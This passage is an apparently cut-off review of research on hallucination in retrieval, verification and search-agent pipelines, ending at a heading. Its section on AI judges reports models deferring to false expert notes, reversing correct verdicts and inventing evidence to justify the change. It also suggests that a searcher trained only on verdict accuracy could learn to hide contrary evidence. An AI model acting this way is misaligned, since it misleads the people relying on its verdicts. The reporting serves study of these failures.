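A model that finds evidence as it goes must also quote or restate that evidence correctly after some reasoning. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) found that small models are bad at this and called the problem "lost in thought".

One test used a dictionary with hundreds of entries, each pairing a number with a random ten-character string. In one version, the prompt gave the number and the model had to return the string. In the other, the model first had to solve a maths problem to get the number. The models usually solved the problem but then often returned the wrong string.

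They then tried to make the second version easier. In cases where the model had solved the maths problem, they cut off its reasoning where it began to look up the entry, and added the right number and the exact characters that come before the string in the dictionary. The model then only had to copy the string. The table shows accuracy with dictionaries of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Plain lookup | Lookup after maths | Lookup after maths, with the start of the entry supplied |
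|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

The inserted text helped surprisingly little. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the number was 2880 and listed more than 250 numbers from the dictionary, but then gave a string that didn't belong to 2880. When the researchers cut its reasoning short and inserted the start of the right entry, it gave the same wrong string.

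Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that text written during reasoning acts as a distractor, but the test doesn't establish this. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens of reasoning in the maths version than in the plain one, yet its accuracy still fell by about half. The amount of reasoning can't explain that drop, though its content might.

The strings in this test have no meaning, so a model can't infer the missing part of one from the rest. Most of a legal clause is easier to copy because the grammar and subject limit what can come next. But the parts that decide a comparison, such as a retention period, a date or a section number, are often as arbitrary as the strings. A model that reasons at length about a policy before quoting the five-year rule might get most of the sentence right and the number wrong.

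### Forcing the model to copy exactly

Whitecross and Rahimi's solution keeps finding and reasoning in one context but controls how the model quotes. They trained models to produce a special marker whenever they need evidence. After the marker, the model can only copy, until it produces a second marker that ends the quotation. At each step, a program allows only these tokens:

allowed = {v : the text copied so far, followed by v, appears in the context}

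Suppose the context contains "for five years" and "within five working days". After copying "five", the model can continue only with "years" or "working". If it copied "for five", it can continue only with "years", however high a probability it assigns to "months".

This guarantees that the quotation exists, but not that it is relevant. The model can also copy from its own earlier output, so if it has already written an invented rule, it can quote that rule word for word. In a compliance check, the program would need to limit copying to the source documents.

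The trained models improved substantially. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 81.8% to 92.8%, and its score on the longest texts rose from 66.8% to 82.9%. Gains were much less consistent on tasks that need long written answers. On another benchmark, the trained Llama model's summarisation score fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

In an ablation, Whitecross and Rahimi trained a version without forced copying, in which the model still marked its quotations but could write anything inside them. Accuracy on the maths lookup fell from 92.8% to 72.1%, but the score rose from 63.4 to 69.5 on questions that need one fact and from 62.2 to 70.2 on those that need several. Forced copying therefore helped with exact strings and hurt on ordinary questions, and comparing documents involves both kinds of work. Removing the reward for quoting the right passages did more harm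 overall, lowering the average from 71.3 to 65.5, while removing forced copying lowered it to 69.4.

*REFACT* (Jin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also trained models to restate facts from the source as they reason, but without forced copying. Part of the reward depended on whether another model could answer the question from the restated facts alone, which directly tests whether an evidence note would be enough for a judge with a fresh context. On five question sets, the average F1 rose from 53.0 to 55.3 for Qwen3-4B and from 56.0 to 58.4 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are small, but both models also wrote much less. The 4B model's reasoning fell from 969 tokens to 401. Selecting evidence well may therefore reduce the amount of text that could mislead the model later.

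### Checking a draft without seeing it

The fact-checking experiments ask whether a model should see its own draft while it checks it. The best-known is *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, from 2023. As described earlier, the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft. It then corrects the draft. The researchers compared four versions:

1. **Joint.** The model writes the checking questions and answers them in one call, with the draft in its context.
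2. **Two-step.** One call writes the questions. A second call answers them all without seeing the draft.
3. **Factored.** Each question gets its own call, which contains neither the draft nor the other questions.
4. **Factor and revise.** After the factored step, further calls compare each answer with the matching statement in the draft and decide whether they agree.

Hiding the draft should help because a model tends to repeat what is already in its context. In the researchers' example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago. With the list still in its context, it might have repeated New York.

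The table shows results for Llama 65B. The list columns give the share of listed items that were correct, and the biography column gives the share of facts that an automatic checker found to be supported.

| Version | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers (F1) | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 46 | 60.8% |
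| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 48 | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft improved the results in every column, but often by less than adding a joint check did. There were only 56 questions about birthplaces, and the published averages imply that the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. Joint checking left 23 right and 55 wrong, two-step checking left 21 and 38, and factored checking left 21 and 44. Joint checking therefore removed 110 wrong names, and hiding the draft removed another 11 to 17. All the versions also removed about a third of the right names.

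The largest gain for biographies came from the comparison step in the fourth version. That step needed both the draft's statement and the independent answer as input. This is fairly close to a split pipeline for comparing documents, in which one stage gets an answer from the evidence without access to the claim's answer, and another compares the two. But the comparison step also added model calls, and the experiment didn't control for the extra computation.

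The wording of the checking questions also mattered. On the category lists, factored checking scored 22% with open questions, such as "Where was she born?", and 19% with yes-or-no questions. With joint checking, both kinds scored 15%. A yes-or-no question contains the claim it tests, so it may bring part of the draft into the fresh context. The difference is small and comes from only 55 list questions, but it suggests asking a compliance model "How long must firms keep transaction records?" rather than "Is two years long enough?"

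Only about 17% of the names in the original birthplace lists were right, whereas the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This gap isn't strong evidence for fresh contexts, because saying where a given person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared even with the draft in the context.

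The experiment involved no retrieval, so Llama 65B answered the checking questions from memory, with little besides the draft to rely on. A model with the regulation in its context should be less likely to repeat an earlier mistake. Newer models may also behave differently. In Song's 2026 test, reviewing work in a fresh session made little difference.

### Checking claims against supplied sources

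George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, tested a similar method with the sources in the context, which makes it closer to comparing documents. The model had to decide whether a summary contained anything that its source didn't support. The method breaks the summary into claims, has a separate call estimate the probability that the source supports each claim, and multiplies the results:

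P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

The formula assumes that the claims are independent. If a summary has ten claims, each 95% likely to be supported, the formula gives it only a 60% chance of being free of errors, so long summaries look suspicious even if every claim is probably supported.

On 4,000 summaries, about half of them with a planted error, the older ChatGPT model (GPT-3.5) judged 71.2% correctly when it listed and checked the claims in separate calls, and 63.3% when it did both in a single call. The difference is well beyond chance, and this is one of the few direct comparisons of merged and separate checking with sources supplied. But the separate calls also let the model reason about each claim at greater length, so the fresh contexts may not explain the whole difference.

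The advantage of separate calls nearly disappeared with the stronger model. GPT-3.5 scored 71.2% with separate calls and 61.2% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary. GPT-4 scored 76.2% and 75.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and both are long out of date, but the result fits the theory that splitting helps only to the extent that a model uses its context badly.

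George and Stuhlmüller also measured hallucination in summaries of eight research abstracts. When they asked GPT-4 to find and correct the errors in its own summary, the average number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When a separate call checked each sentence against only the abstracts cited in that sentence, and GPT-4 then used the critiques to revise its summary, the average fell from 1.26 to 0.69. The two tests had different baselines, so their results aren't directly comparable.

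The same kind of checker both guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so the evidence for the drop may be partly circular. The researchers checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Many of the real errors were subtle, such as citing two papers for a claim that only one of them supports, or presenting a study's purpose as its result. A compliance check could make the same mistake by treating a regulation's aim as a requirement.

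### A case where merging helped

Some pairs of steps do not benefit from separation. A fact-checking system that uses web search usually splits an answer into claims, writes a search query for each, searches, and gives a verdict on each claim. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merges the first two stages, so that one model writes the claims and their queries in a single call. It keeps the search and the verdict separate.

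These particular steps are worth merging because a search query may need context that an extracted claim lacks. Suppose the answer to be checked reads "It opened in 1889, after two years of work." A later stage that receives only the claim "It opened in 1889" can't write a useful query, because the claim doesn't name the building. A model that still has the original question and answer can name the building and search for its opening date.

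Performance clearly dropped when the researchers replaced their merged model with two separate steps. But they had fine-tuned the merged model on 1,800 carefully filtered examples, while the separate steps used a larger model with only a prompt and a few examples. The drop could therefore come from the lack of fine-tuning rather than from splitting the steps. A fair test would require fine-tuning models for the separate steps as well.

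In another ablation, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the claims themselves as search queries, and the overall F1 for detecting hallucinations fell by 4.82 points. So it helped to give the judge a complete statement and the search engine a separate short query, even though both were generated in one call.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdict stage on its own. On 93 claims for which people found the search results sufficient, the judging model agreed with the human verdict 91.4% of the time. They conclude that the main weakness is in the earlier stages. But an error rate of about 9% per claim is significant, especially for an answer with many claims.

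*JointCQ* supports separating search from judgement, since its system keeps the two apart, but it writes each claim and its query together. Both need the same information, so splitting them would lose some of it for no obvious benefit. The same consideration applies when deciding how to divide the work of comparing documents.

### Words that change meaning between stages

A later stage may misread what an earlier stage wrote, even when it receives all the information. This problem is the main subject of *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier in which a verdict contradicted its explanation.

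In one of its scenarios, a patient's record lists a "previous dose" of 15 mg and a "current dose" of 20 mg. An assistant proposes 25 mg and must state the previous dose to return to if the patient reacts badly. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. But a second model that checks the draft may find "previous dose: 15 mg" in the record and flag 20 mg as an error. A third model then has to check whether the flag is correct.

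The experiment used ten scenarios of this kind, each in three versions. In one version, the draft was right and the objection wrong. In the other two, the draft was wrong and the objection right, but only one of these objections included the reasoning. The draft and the objection were fixed texts written for the experiment, so only the third model's verdict varied.

Six models judged the objections at various levels of reasoning effort. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy on right objections and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that ignored the text would be expected to score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 15.6% with reasoning off and 94.2% at its highest setting, while Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 94% at every setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 accepted every wrong objection and rejected most of the right ones, as it would if it usually took "previous" to mean whatever the record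 labelled "previous".

A separate model analysed the explanations behind the wrong verdicts. When the draft was right, about two-thirds of the explanations never mentioned the correct reading of "previous". Most of the others mentioned it but still followed the label in the record. When the objection explained the correct reading and the third model still gave the wrong verdict, the model's explanation always mentioned that reading and nearly always dismissed it.

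The researcher then removed the labels that an earlier stage had attached to each objection, such as the error category "hallucinations" and a risk level, but kept the objection's analysis unchanged. This significantly improved results for four of the 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort, by up to 11.5 points. Similarly, in the patent experiment by Knappich and colleagues, accuracy rose when the final call no longer received summaries from earlier calls.

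The scenarios were designed to be ambiguous, so they don't show how often real pipelines make this mistake. The third model had the full record, the draft and the objection in its context, so a shared context didn't prevent the error. A judge with a fresh context would be worse off if its evidence note contained only "return to the previous dose", because it couldn't check the record. Writing "return to 20 mg, the dose before this change" would remove the ambiguity. The same applies to a note about "the current rule" when the library holds both a two-year and a five-year version.

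## Search agents that retrieve and reason by turns

A strict split between searching and reasoning fails when a system can't find all the evidence before it starts judging it. Suppose a regulation tells firms to keep transaction records for "the period set out in Schedule 3". A company checking its two-year policy has to read that clause, see that the number is elsewhere, and then search for the schedule. It couldn't have searched for the schedule first, because nothing in the policy mentions it. Search agents handle this by alternating between searching and reasoning, and their results are the best argument against separating the two completely.

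### The agent loop

The agent reasons about the question and writes a search query. The system runs the search and adds the results to the context. The agent reads them, reasons again, and either writes another query or answers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, write one run of this loop as a sequence:

s₁, o₁, s₂, o₂, …, s_T, a

Each s is a stretch of reasoning, each o is the set of passages that a search returned, and a is the answer. In Search-R1, a 2025 system that several later experiments build on, the whole sequence stays in the context. Search-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

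*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the director of a film identified only as the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. A page about the director may mention neither the wall nor 1989, so a search using the question's own words could easily miss it, and the agent has to identify the film first. In the paper's example, it settled on *Driving Miss Daisy*, a 1989 film that won at the ceremony held in 1990, whereas *Rain Man* won at the 1989 ceremony. Basing later searches on earlier conclusions lets the agent find the director, but if it picks the wrong film, even a well-written query will be for the wrong director.

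IRCoT, published in 2023, was an early method of this kind and searched after every sentence of reasoning. When Guo, Wu and Yiu ran it with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MuSiQue, it scored an F1 of 65.4, compared with 59.4 for a single search. But in results that Xu, Wang and colleagues reproduce from the Search-R1 paper, IRCoT averaged 23.9% across seven question sets, while plain RAG averaged 30.4%. Those tests used much smaller models, which may not reason well enough to choose useful searches.

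### Iterative search against ideal evidence

If search by turns only helped to find the right passages, then supplying those passages at the start should work at least as well. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested this with eleven models and 1,186 chemistry questions, each needing one to four linked facts. They used three conditions:

1. The model answered from memory.
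2. The model received all the paragraphs that the question was based on and nothing else. Even a four-fact question came with only about 750 tokens of text.
3. The model searched up to five times, writing a partial answer before each new query.

Average accuracy was 37.2% from memory, 69.1% with the ideal paragraphs and 80.9% with iterative search. All eleven models did better with iterative search than with the ideal paragraphs, with gains ranging from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 for GPT-4o.

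Much of this gain comes from the extra visible reasoning GPT-4o did when it searched. It wrote about 449 tokens per question when searching, compared with about 10 when it had the ideal paragraphs. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the ideal paragraphs again, this time with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Ideal paragraphs | Ideal paragraphs, step-by-step reasoning | Iterative search |
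|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction closed about four-fifths of the gap. For any one model, the remaining 3 or 4 points are barely more than chance could produce, although all three models show the same pattern. Output length doesn't explain the remainder, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off wrote more with the ideal paragraphs (910 tokens) than in the loop (715). The extra text the model read in the loop might explain it, since each search returned ten passages and some may have stated a fact more clearly than the original paragraph did. Giving the model the ideal paragraphs one at a time would show whether reading in stages helps by itself.

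The result also isn't evidence for a shared context, because this system discards most passages from earlier searches, much as a selector does when it writes an evidence note. At each step, the model receives the ten new passages, up to two passages from each earlier search, and its earlier queries and partial answers. By the fifth search, it has at most 18 of the 50 passages. Astaraki and colleagues didn't compare this trimmed context with a full history or with a fresh context for the final answer.

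So the study is evidence against searching only once, before any reasoning. A split pipeline can avoid that limitation if the judge can request more information. In the records example, the judge could request Schedule 3, and the searcher could return another short note.

### How the chemistry agents failed

On questions that a model couldn't answer from memory, average accuracy was 77.9% when the searches returned something about every necessary fact and 49.2% when they missed at least one. Yet when models answered incorrectly, the right answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text 87.3% of the time. This figure overstates how often the models misread good evidence, since the right answer can appear in a passage that doesn't show why it is correct.

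In another type of failure, similar to the premature note that a policy looks fine, the agent settled on a chemical family close to the right one, such as benzylic compounds instead of phenoxyl ones, and kept searching for it. This happened in 11% of GPT-5's runs and 24% of Mistral Large's. Average accuracy was 30.9% in these runs and 84.8% in the others. Harder questions probably make both this error and a wrong answer more likely, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

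Agents also stopped searching too early. GPT-5 was the worst at this on multi-fact questions it could already answer from memory. On 31.8% of these questions, it stopped after the first search without evidence for every step. Its final answer may well have been right but would still count as a hallucination under the stricter definition.

After searching, models also gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate was 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of searching.

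### Timing, context and weights

Arguments about whether to separate search from judgement often combine three different choices. The first is when to search, either once in advance or whenever the reasoning reaches a gap. The second is which text the model has in its context when it gives its verdict. The third is whether the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are used for both search and judgement.

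A system can separate any of these without separating the others. A model could find the five-year rule, search again for an exemption, and then pass only those two clauses to a new call of the same model. That system searches by turns and has separate contexts but shared weights. Search-R1 combines search and judgement in all three respects.

The system that Guo, Wu and Yiu built changes the timing. A small classifier divides the model's reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens. At the end of each step, the system calculates an uncertainty score:

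uncertainty = 0.40 × U_verb + 0.35 × U_ent + 0.25 × U_cons

U_verb is based on the confidence the model states. U_ent measures how ambiguous the names in the step are in the document collection, or how poorly the collection covers them. U_cons measures how much several alternative continuations disagree. A trained policy uses the score to decide whether to search. If it decides to search, the system pauses the model, adds the retrieved evidence after the completed step, and has the model continue.

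On MuSiQue, this method reached an F1 of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4 and 3.4 searches for IRCoT. When Guo, Wu and Yiu replaced the uncertainty score with random values, the number of searches stayed the same but F1 fell to 62.7, so the timing of the searches mattered more than their number. The experiment doesn't show that evidence has to arrive between steps, because no version inserted evidence in the middle of a step.

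The system also cuts the retrieved text to about a quarter of its length before adding it. Without this cut, F1 was nearly the same, at 70.8, so the extra sentences did little harm in this setting. The scores measure only the answers, not whether the reasoning became better supported.

### Passing on findings instead of documents

Other designs keep the loop but change what enters the main context. Search-o1 (2025) uses a separate step to extract useful information from the documents and adds only that to the reasoning. In the Search-R1 paper's comparison, Search-o1 averaged 20.6% across the seven question sets, below plain RAG's 30.4%. This is a poor test of Search-o1, which was meant for large reasoning models, but the result suggests that an extraction step isn't enough on its own.

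In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a similar step to a trained 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. After each search, GPT-4.1-mini extracted relevant facts and added them to a running list. The agent received the list along with the newest documents, so this step didn't keep distractors out.

On 500 questions, exact-match accuracy rose from 46.4% to 49.0%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.39 to 2.14. The net gain of 13 questions could be chance. If it is real, it may come from GPT-4.1-mini being better at reading documents rather than from the extra call. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a version in which the Search-R1 model wrote its own list. They did test removing documents that the agent had already retrieved, which raised accuracy to 47.8% but led to slightly more searches.

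RECON goes further and gives the agent a summary of each search's results instead of the documents. A separate 3-billion-parameter model writes the summaries. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained this model first to recognise relevant passages and then to imitate summaries by GPT-4o-mini. They kept its weights fixed while they trained the agent.

Compared with Search-R1, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 34.7% for the 3B agent and from 43.1% to 44.4% for the 7B agent. Both agents improved on six of the seven question sets. The 7B agent's context was 35% shorter, and each answer took 31% less time.

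However, RECON could use five passages per search and up to five searches, whereas the Search-R1 baseline was limited to three of each. When Xu, Wang and colleagues skipped the summariser's relevance training but kept the larger limits, the 3B agent's accuracy fell to 29.5% and the 7B agent's training eventually collapsed. This ablation shows that a bad summariser does harm. To show that a good one beats the original documents, they would have to give Search-R1 the larger limits without any summariser.

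One of the researchers also read 100 of the summaries and found that 14 had lost information that could matter for the answer, including names, dates and numbers. These details often decide the verdict in a compliance check. An agent can search again if it notices the gap, but a summary that firms must "retain records" doesn't show that the source also specified five years.

RECON also leaves the agent's own reasoning in the context. It can filter out distractors, but a premature conclusion from the first search is still there when the agent writes its answer.

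### Training the searcher and the answerer apart

Separating the weights is another matter. The 2025 system s3 trains only a searcher and leaves the answering model fixed. It rewards the searcher for how much its passages improve the answers:

reward = accuracy with the searcher's passages − accuracy with plain RAG's passages

The searcher earns no reward on a question that the fixed model answers equally well after an ordinary search. Because a reward like this depends only on whether the verdict is right, a searcher trained on comparisons could learn to supply one-sided evidence for the likelier verdict and leave out an exemption that a compliance officer would want to see.

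Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *ShiftRAG*, argue that training one set of weights for both retrieval and answering harms both. They started from one language model and added small sets of extra weights, called adapters. The model turns questions and documents into vectors for retrieval and writes text to answer. The table compares their results on HotpotQA when they trained the two tasks together and apart. Recall is the share of the necessary documents that appear in the top five results.

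| Training | Adapters | Recall | Exact-match accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Shared | 63.0% | 13.0% | 21 hours |
| Together | Separate | 68.7% | 47.3% | 23 hours |
| Apart | Separate | 82.1% | 56.1% | 10 hours |

The explanation lies in the gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce each task's error. If a training step of size η follows the gradient for answering, the retrieval error changes by approximately:

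change in retrieval error ≈ −η × (g_retrieval · g_answering)

When the product in brackets is negative, an update that improves answering makes retrieval worse. With the shared adapter, Ko and colleagues found a negative product in 84% of updates.

This is good evidence of a conflict between making vectors and writing text. It is much weaker evidence of a conflict in agents such as Search-R1, which use a separate retriever and write both queries and answers as text. Writing queries and writing answers may be compatible tasks. The better answers in the last row are also partly due to better retrieval, which gave the answering model more of the right documents.

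ShiftRAG separates the weights but passes more information between the stages than usual. Along with the text of each passage, the answering model receives five vectors that carry information about how well the passage matched the question. Without them, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 56.1% to 52.3%. Replacing them with relevance scores stated in words gave 53.3%.

Giving the judge the match scores could hurt some comparisons. In Bacellar's study of software vulnerabilities, the outdated disclosure tended to match the question better than the release note that overrode it, so a judge that also received the scores might give even more weight to the disclosure. Ko and colleagues present ShiftRAG as a way to reduce hallucination, but their main tests measure retrieval and correct answers, not unsupported statements.

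### Whether search agents correct their own errors

An agent that keeps its earlier conclusions in context needs to be able to abandon wrong ones. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether four models could do this on hard search questions in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They recorded a wrong answer that each model had given without evidence, then put it back into the conversation either as the model's own confident earlier answer or as a claim by an insistent user.

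In the first part, the models couldn't search. They received the same passages, which contained the right answer, whether or not the earlier wrong answer was present, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier text, as the two staged arms of the four-arm test would. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Model's own confident earlier answer | User insists on the answer |
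|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Removing the earlier answer would have gained at most two points for three of the four models, but a fresh context would have helped Nemotron much more. When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the wrong answer, so most of its lost accuracy did not come from hallucination.

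The earlier answer did much more harm when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer. With such passages and no earlier answer, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When the context included its own confident wrong answer, it abstained on only 190 of those questions and repeated the wrong answer on 160. A fresh context may therefore matter most when the search has failed and the model should answer "cannot tell".

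In the second part, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches for up to 20 rounds. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of right documents found by 8.6 points but barely changed accuracy. Even with a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of those runs.

Pagadala and colleagues then put the decisive passages into the context at the start. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, about the same rate as when it had the passages and no search tool (89 of 100). Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs, compared with 93 of 104 without the tool. In 19 of the 51, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. A few other failures were formatting errors, and correcting for them raises its correct runs from 21 to 25.

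These tests used only about 25 questions per model, but Nemotron's drop is too large to be chance. The drop suggests that splitting helps in a way that has little to do with hallucination, because a judge that can't search has to stop and answer.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

A suggested verdict can also come from outside the loop, for example from a cheaper first check or a colleague's note. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether gathering evidence protects a judge from such suggestions. Four models, which could run code, query databases and inspect files, judged whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. The researchers then repeated each judgement with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

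The false notes led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, but then deferred to the "expert" and marked the work as failed. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led the judge to reverse about 10% of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the runs with and without the note and sort the harmful changes into three types. One panel member, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the judges being tested. In over-trust, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the suggested verdict. In hallucination, it invented evidence or a requirement to justify the change. In under-investigation, it stopped at the first sign that the note was right. Over-trust made up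 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus. Two smaller open models had a more even mix of the three types.

The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more investigative steps, while the open models changed them less often in their longer runs. These correlations are weak, and difficult cases may simply take more steps.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in small, older models that accumulated documents, some of them misleading, over a conversation. The models often acknowledged that the documents contradicted each other, but acknowledging it had little connection with whether their final advice was safe. The automated judges agreed poorly with people, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a smaller set of human labels showed the same gap.

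Over-trust is a problem for split pipelines too. If the searcher writes "the policy appears to comply" in its evidence note, a judge with a fresh context still receives a suggested verdict. In Brown and colleagues' tests, telling the judge that a fault existed had a much larger effect than asking it to check for one. A note had about half as much effect in the middle of the record as in the system prompt or at the end. An agent's own interim remarks usually sit in the middle, so they may have less influence than the expert notes did.

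Instructions helped to varying degrees. Telling Sonnet 4.6 not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. The note always contradicted the judge's verdict, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for every criterion lowered the share of correct verdicts overturned only to 16%, perhaps because an over-trusting judge has usually found the right evidence already.

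## Hallucination observed in legal, research and business systems

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a system and kept the rest fixed. In an audit, researchers instead give a whole system realistic questions and count the errors. Audits show what kinds of hallucination people meet in practice and roughly how often. But they rarely vary the design, so they can't show whether the same system would have hallucinated less if it had judged the evidence in a separate step.

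### An audit of legal question answering

In August 2026, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli audited eight systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, using 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law, in English) and Luxembourg's civil code (in French). They had introduced the questions in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). Each system paired one of four models with either BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, or E5, a retriever that compares vectors. All eight used plain RAG and retrieved ten passages per question.

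An automatic checker split each answer into claims and labelled each claim supported, contradicted or neutral (neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence). The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
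| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.33% | 22.0% |

Neither BM25 nor E5 was the better retriever overall. Switching from BM25 to E5 nearly doubled GPT-5's hallucination rate on the GDPR but cut Mixtral's rate on the civil code by two-thirds.

The share of answers that contain a hallucination also depends on how much a model writes. On the GDPR, GPT-4 with BM25 hallucinated in 2.9% of its claims, compared with 4.7% for Mixtral with E5. But GPT-4 made more than twice as many claims per answer, so more of its answers contained a hallucination.

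To check the results, the researchers had a legal expert write 142 new questions. On these, GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 33.8% of its civil-law answers, about four times its earlier rate. GPT-4 with E5 now had the lowest rates, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. Das and colleagues consider the overall trends similar, but a company would have chosen a different system depending on which set of results it used.

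Among the expert's GDPR questions, those with a false premise led all six systems in this second test to hallucinate more often than general research questions did. One such question was about how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it contains no such requirement. An employee who asks which rule lets the company delete transaction records after two years similarly assumes that such a rule exists.

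### Contradicted and unsupported claims

The audit also gives a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. Stating that firms may delete records after two years, when the law requires five, is a worse error than adding a detail the passages don't mention. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, 36.2% of answers contained a hallucinated claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one.

However, the strict rate can't be a simple subset of the main one, because it is sometimes higher. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate was 16.6% and the main rate was 8.33%. Judging by the benchmark's definitions, the strict rate probably includes claims that contradict the reference answer even when a retrieved passage supports them. The benchmark's hallucination score, which the audit's main claim-level rates match, leaves out any claim that a retrieved passage supports, even if the reference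 answer doesn't support it.

If so, the main rates leave out some cases where a model faithfully repeats a misleading passage, an error that a separate judge is supposed to prevent. The benchmark counts some of these cases separately. With Llama-3.1-8B and BM25, 13.7% of all claims about the civil code matched an irrelevant passage but not the reference answer, compared with 2.0% for the GDPR. Some of these claims may be true, since a reference answer doesn't list every correct detail.

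### Real sources that don't support the answer

An earlier audit by Magesh and colleagues, which Das and colleagues summarise, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of questions. Their most common error was to cite a real legal source that didn't support the answer. Those products have since changed, but newer systems make the same kind of error.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, with two follow-up questions each. For law, research and medicine, it required citations and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. The table shows how often claims about research papers failed each check.

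| Model | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources, but it did less to ensure that the sources supported their claims. About half of GPT-5.2's claims still failed the check for support. One reason is that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they may have cited papers they had only seen summarised. On legal questions, search lowered Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. Both models are now out of date.

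Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. This fits the theory that a model's own text can mislead it. However, follow-up questions often concern the same sources, and Fan and colleagues didn't test the same questions with the earlier answers removed.

### Tracing an error through a research agent

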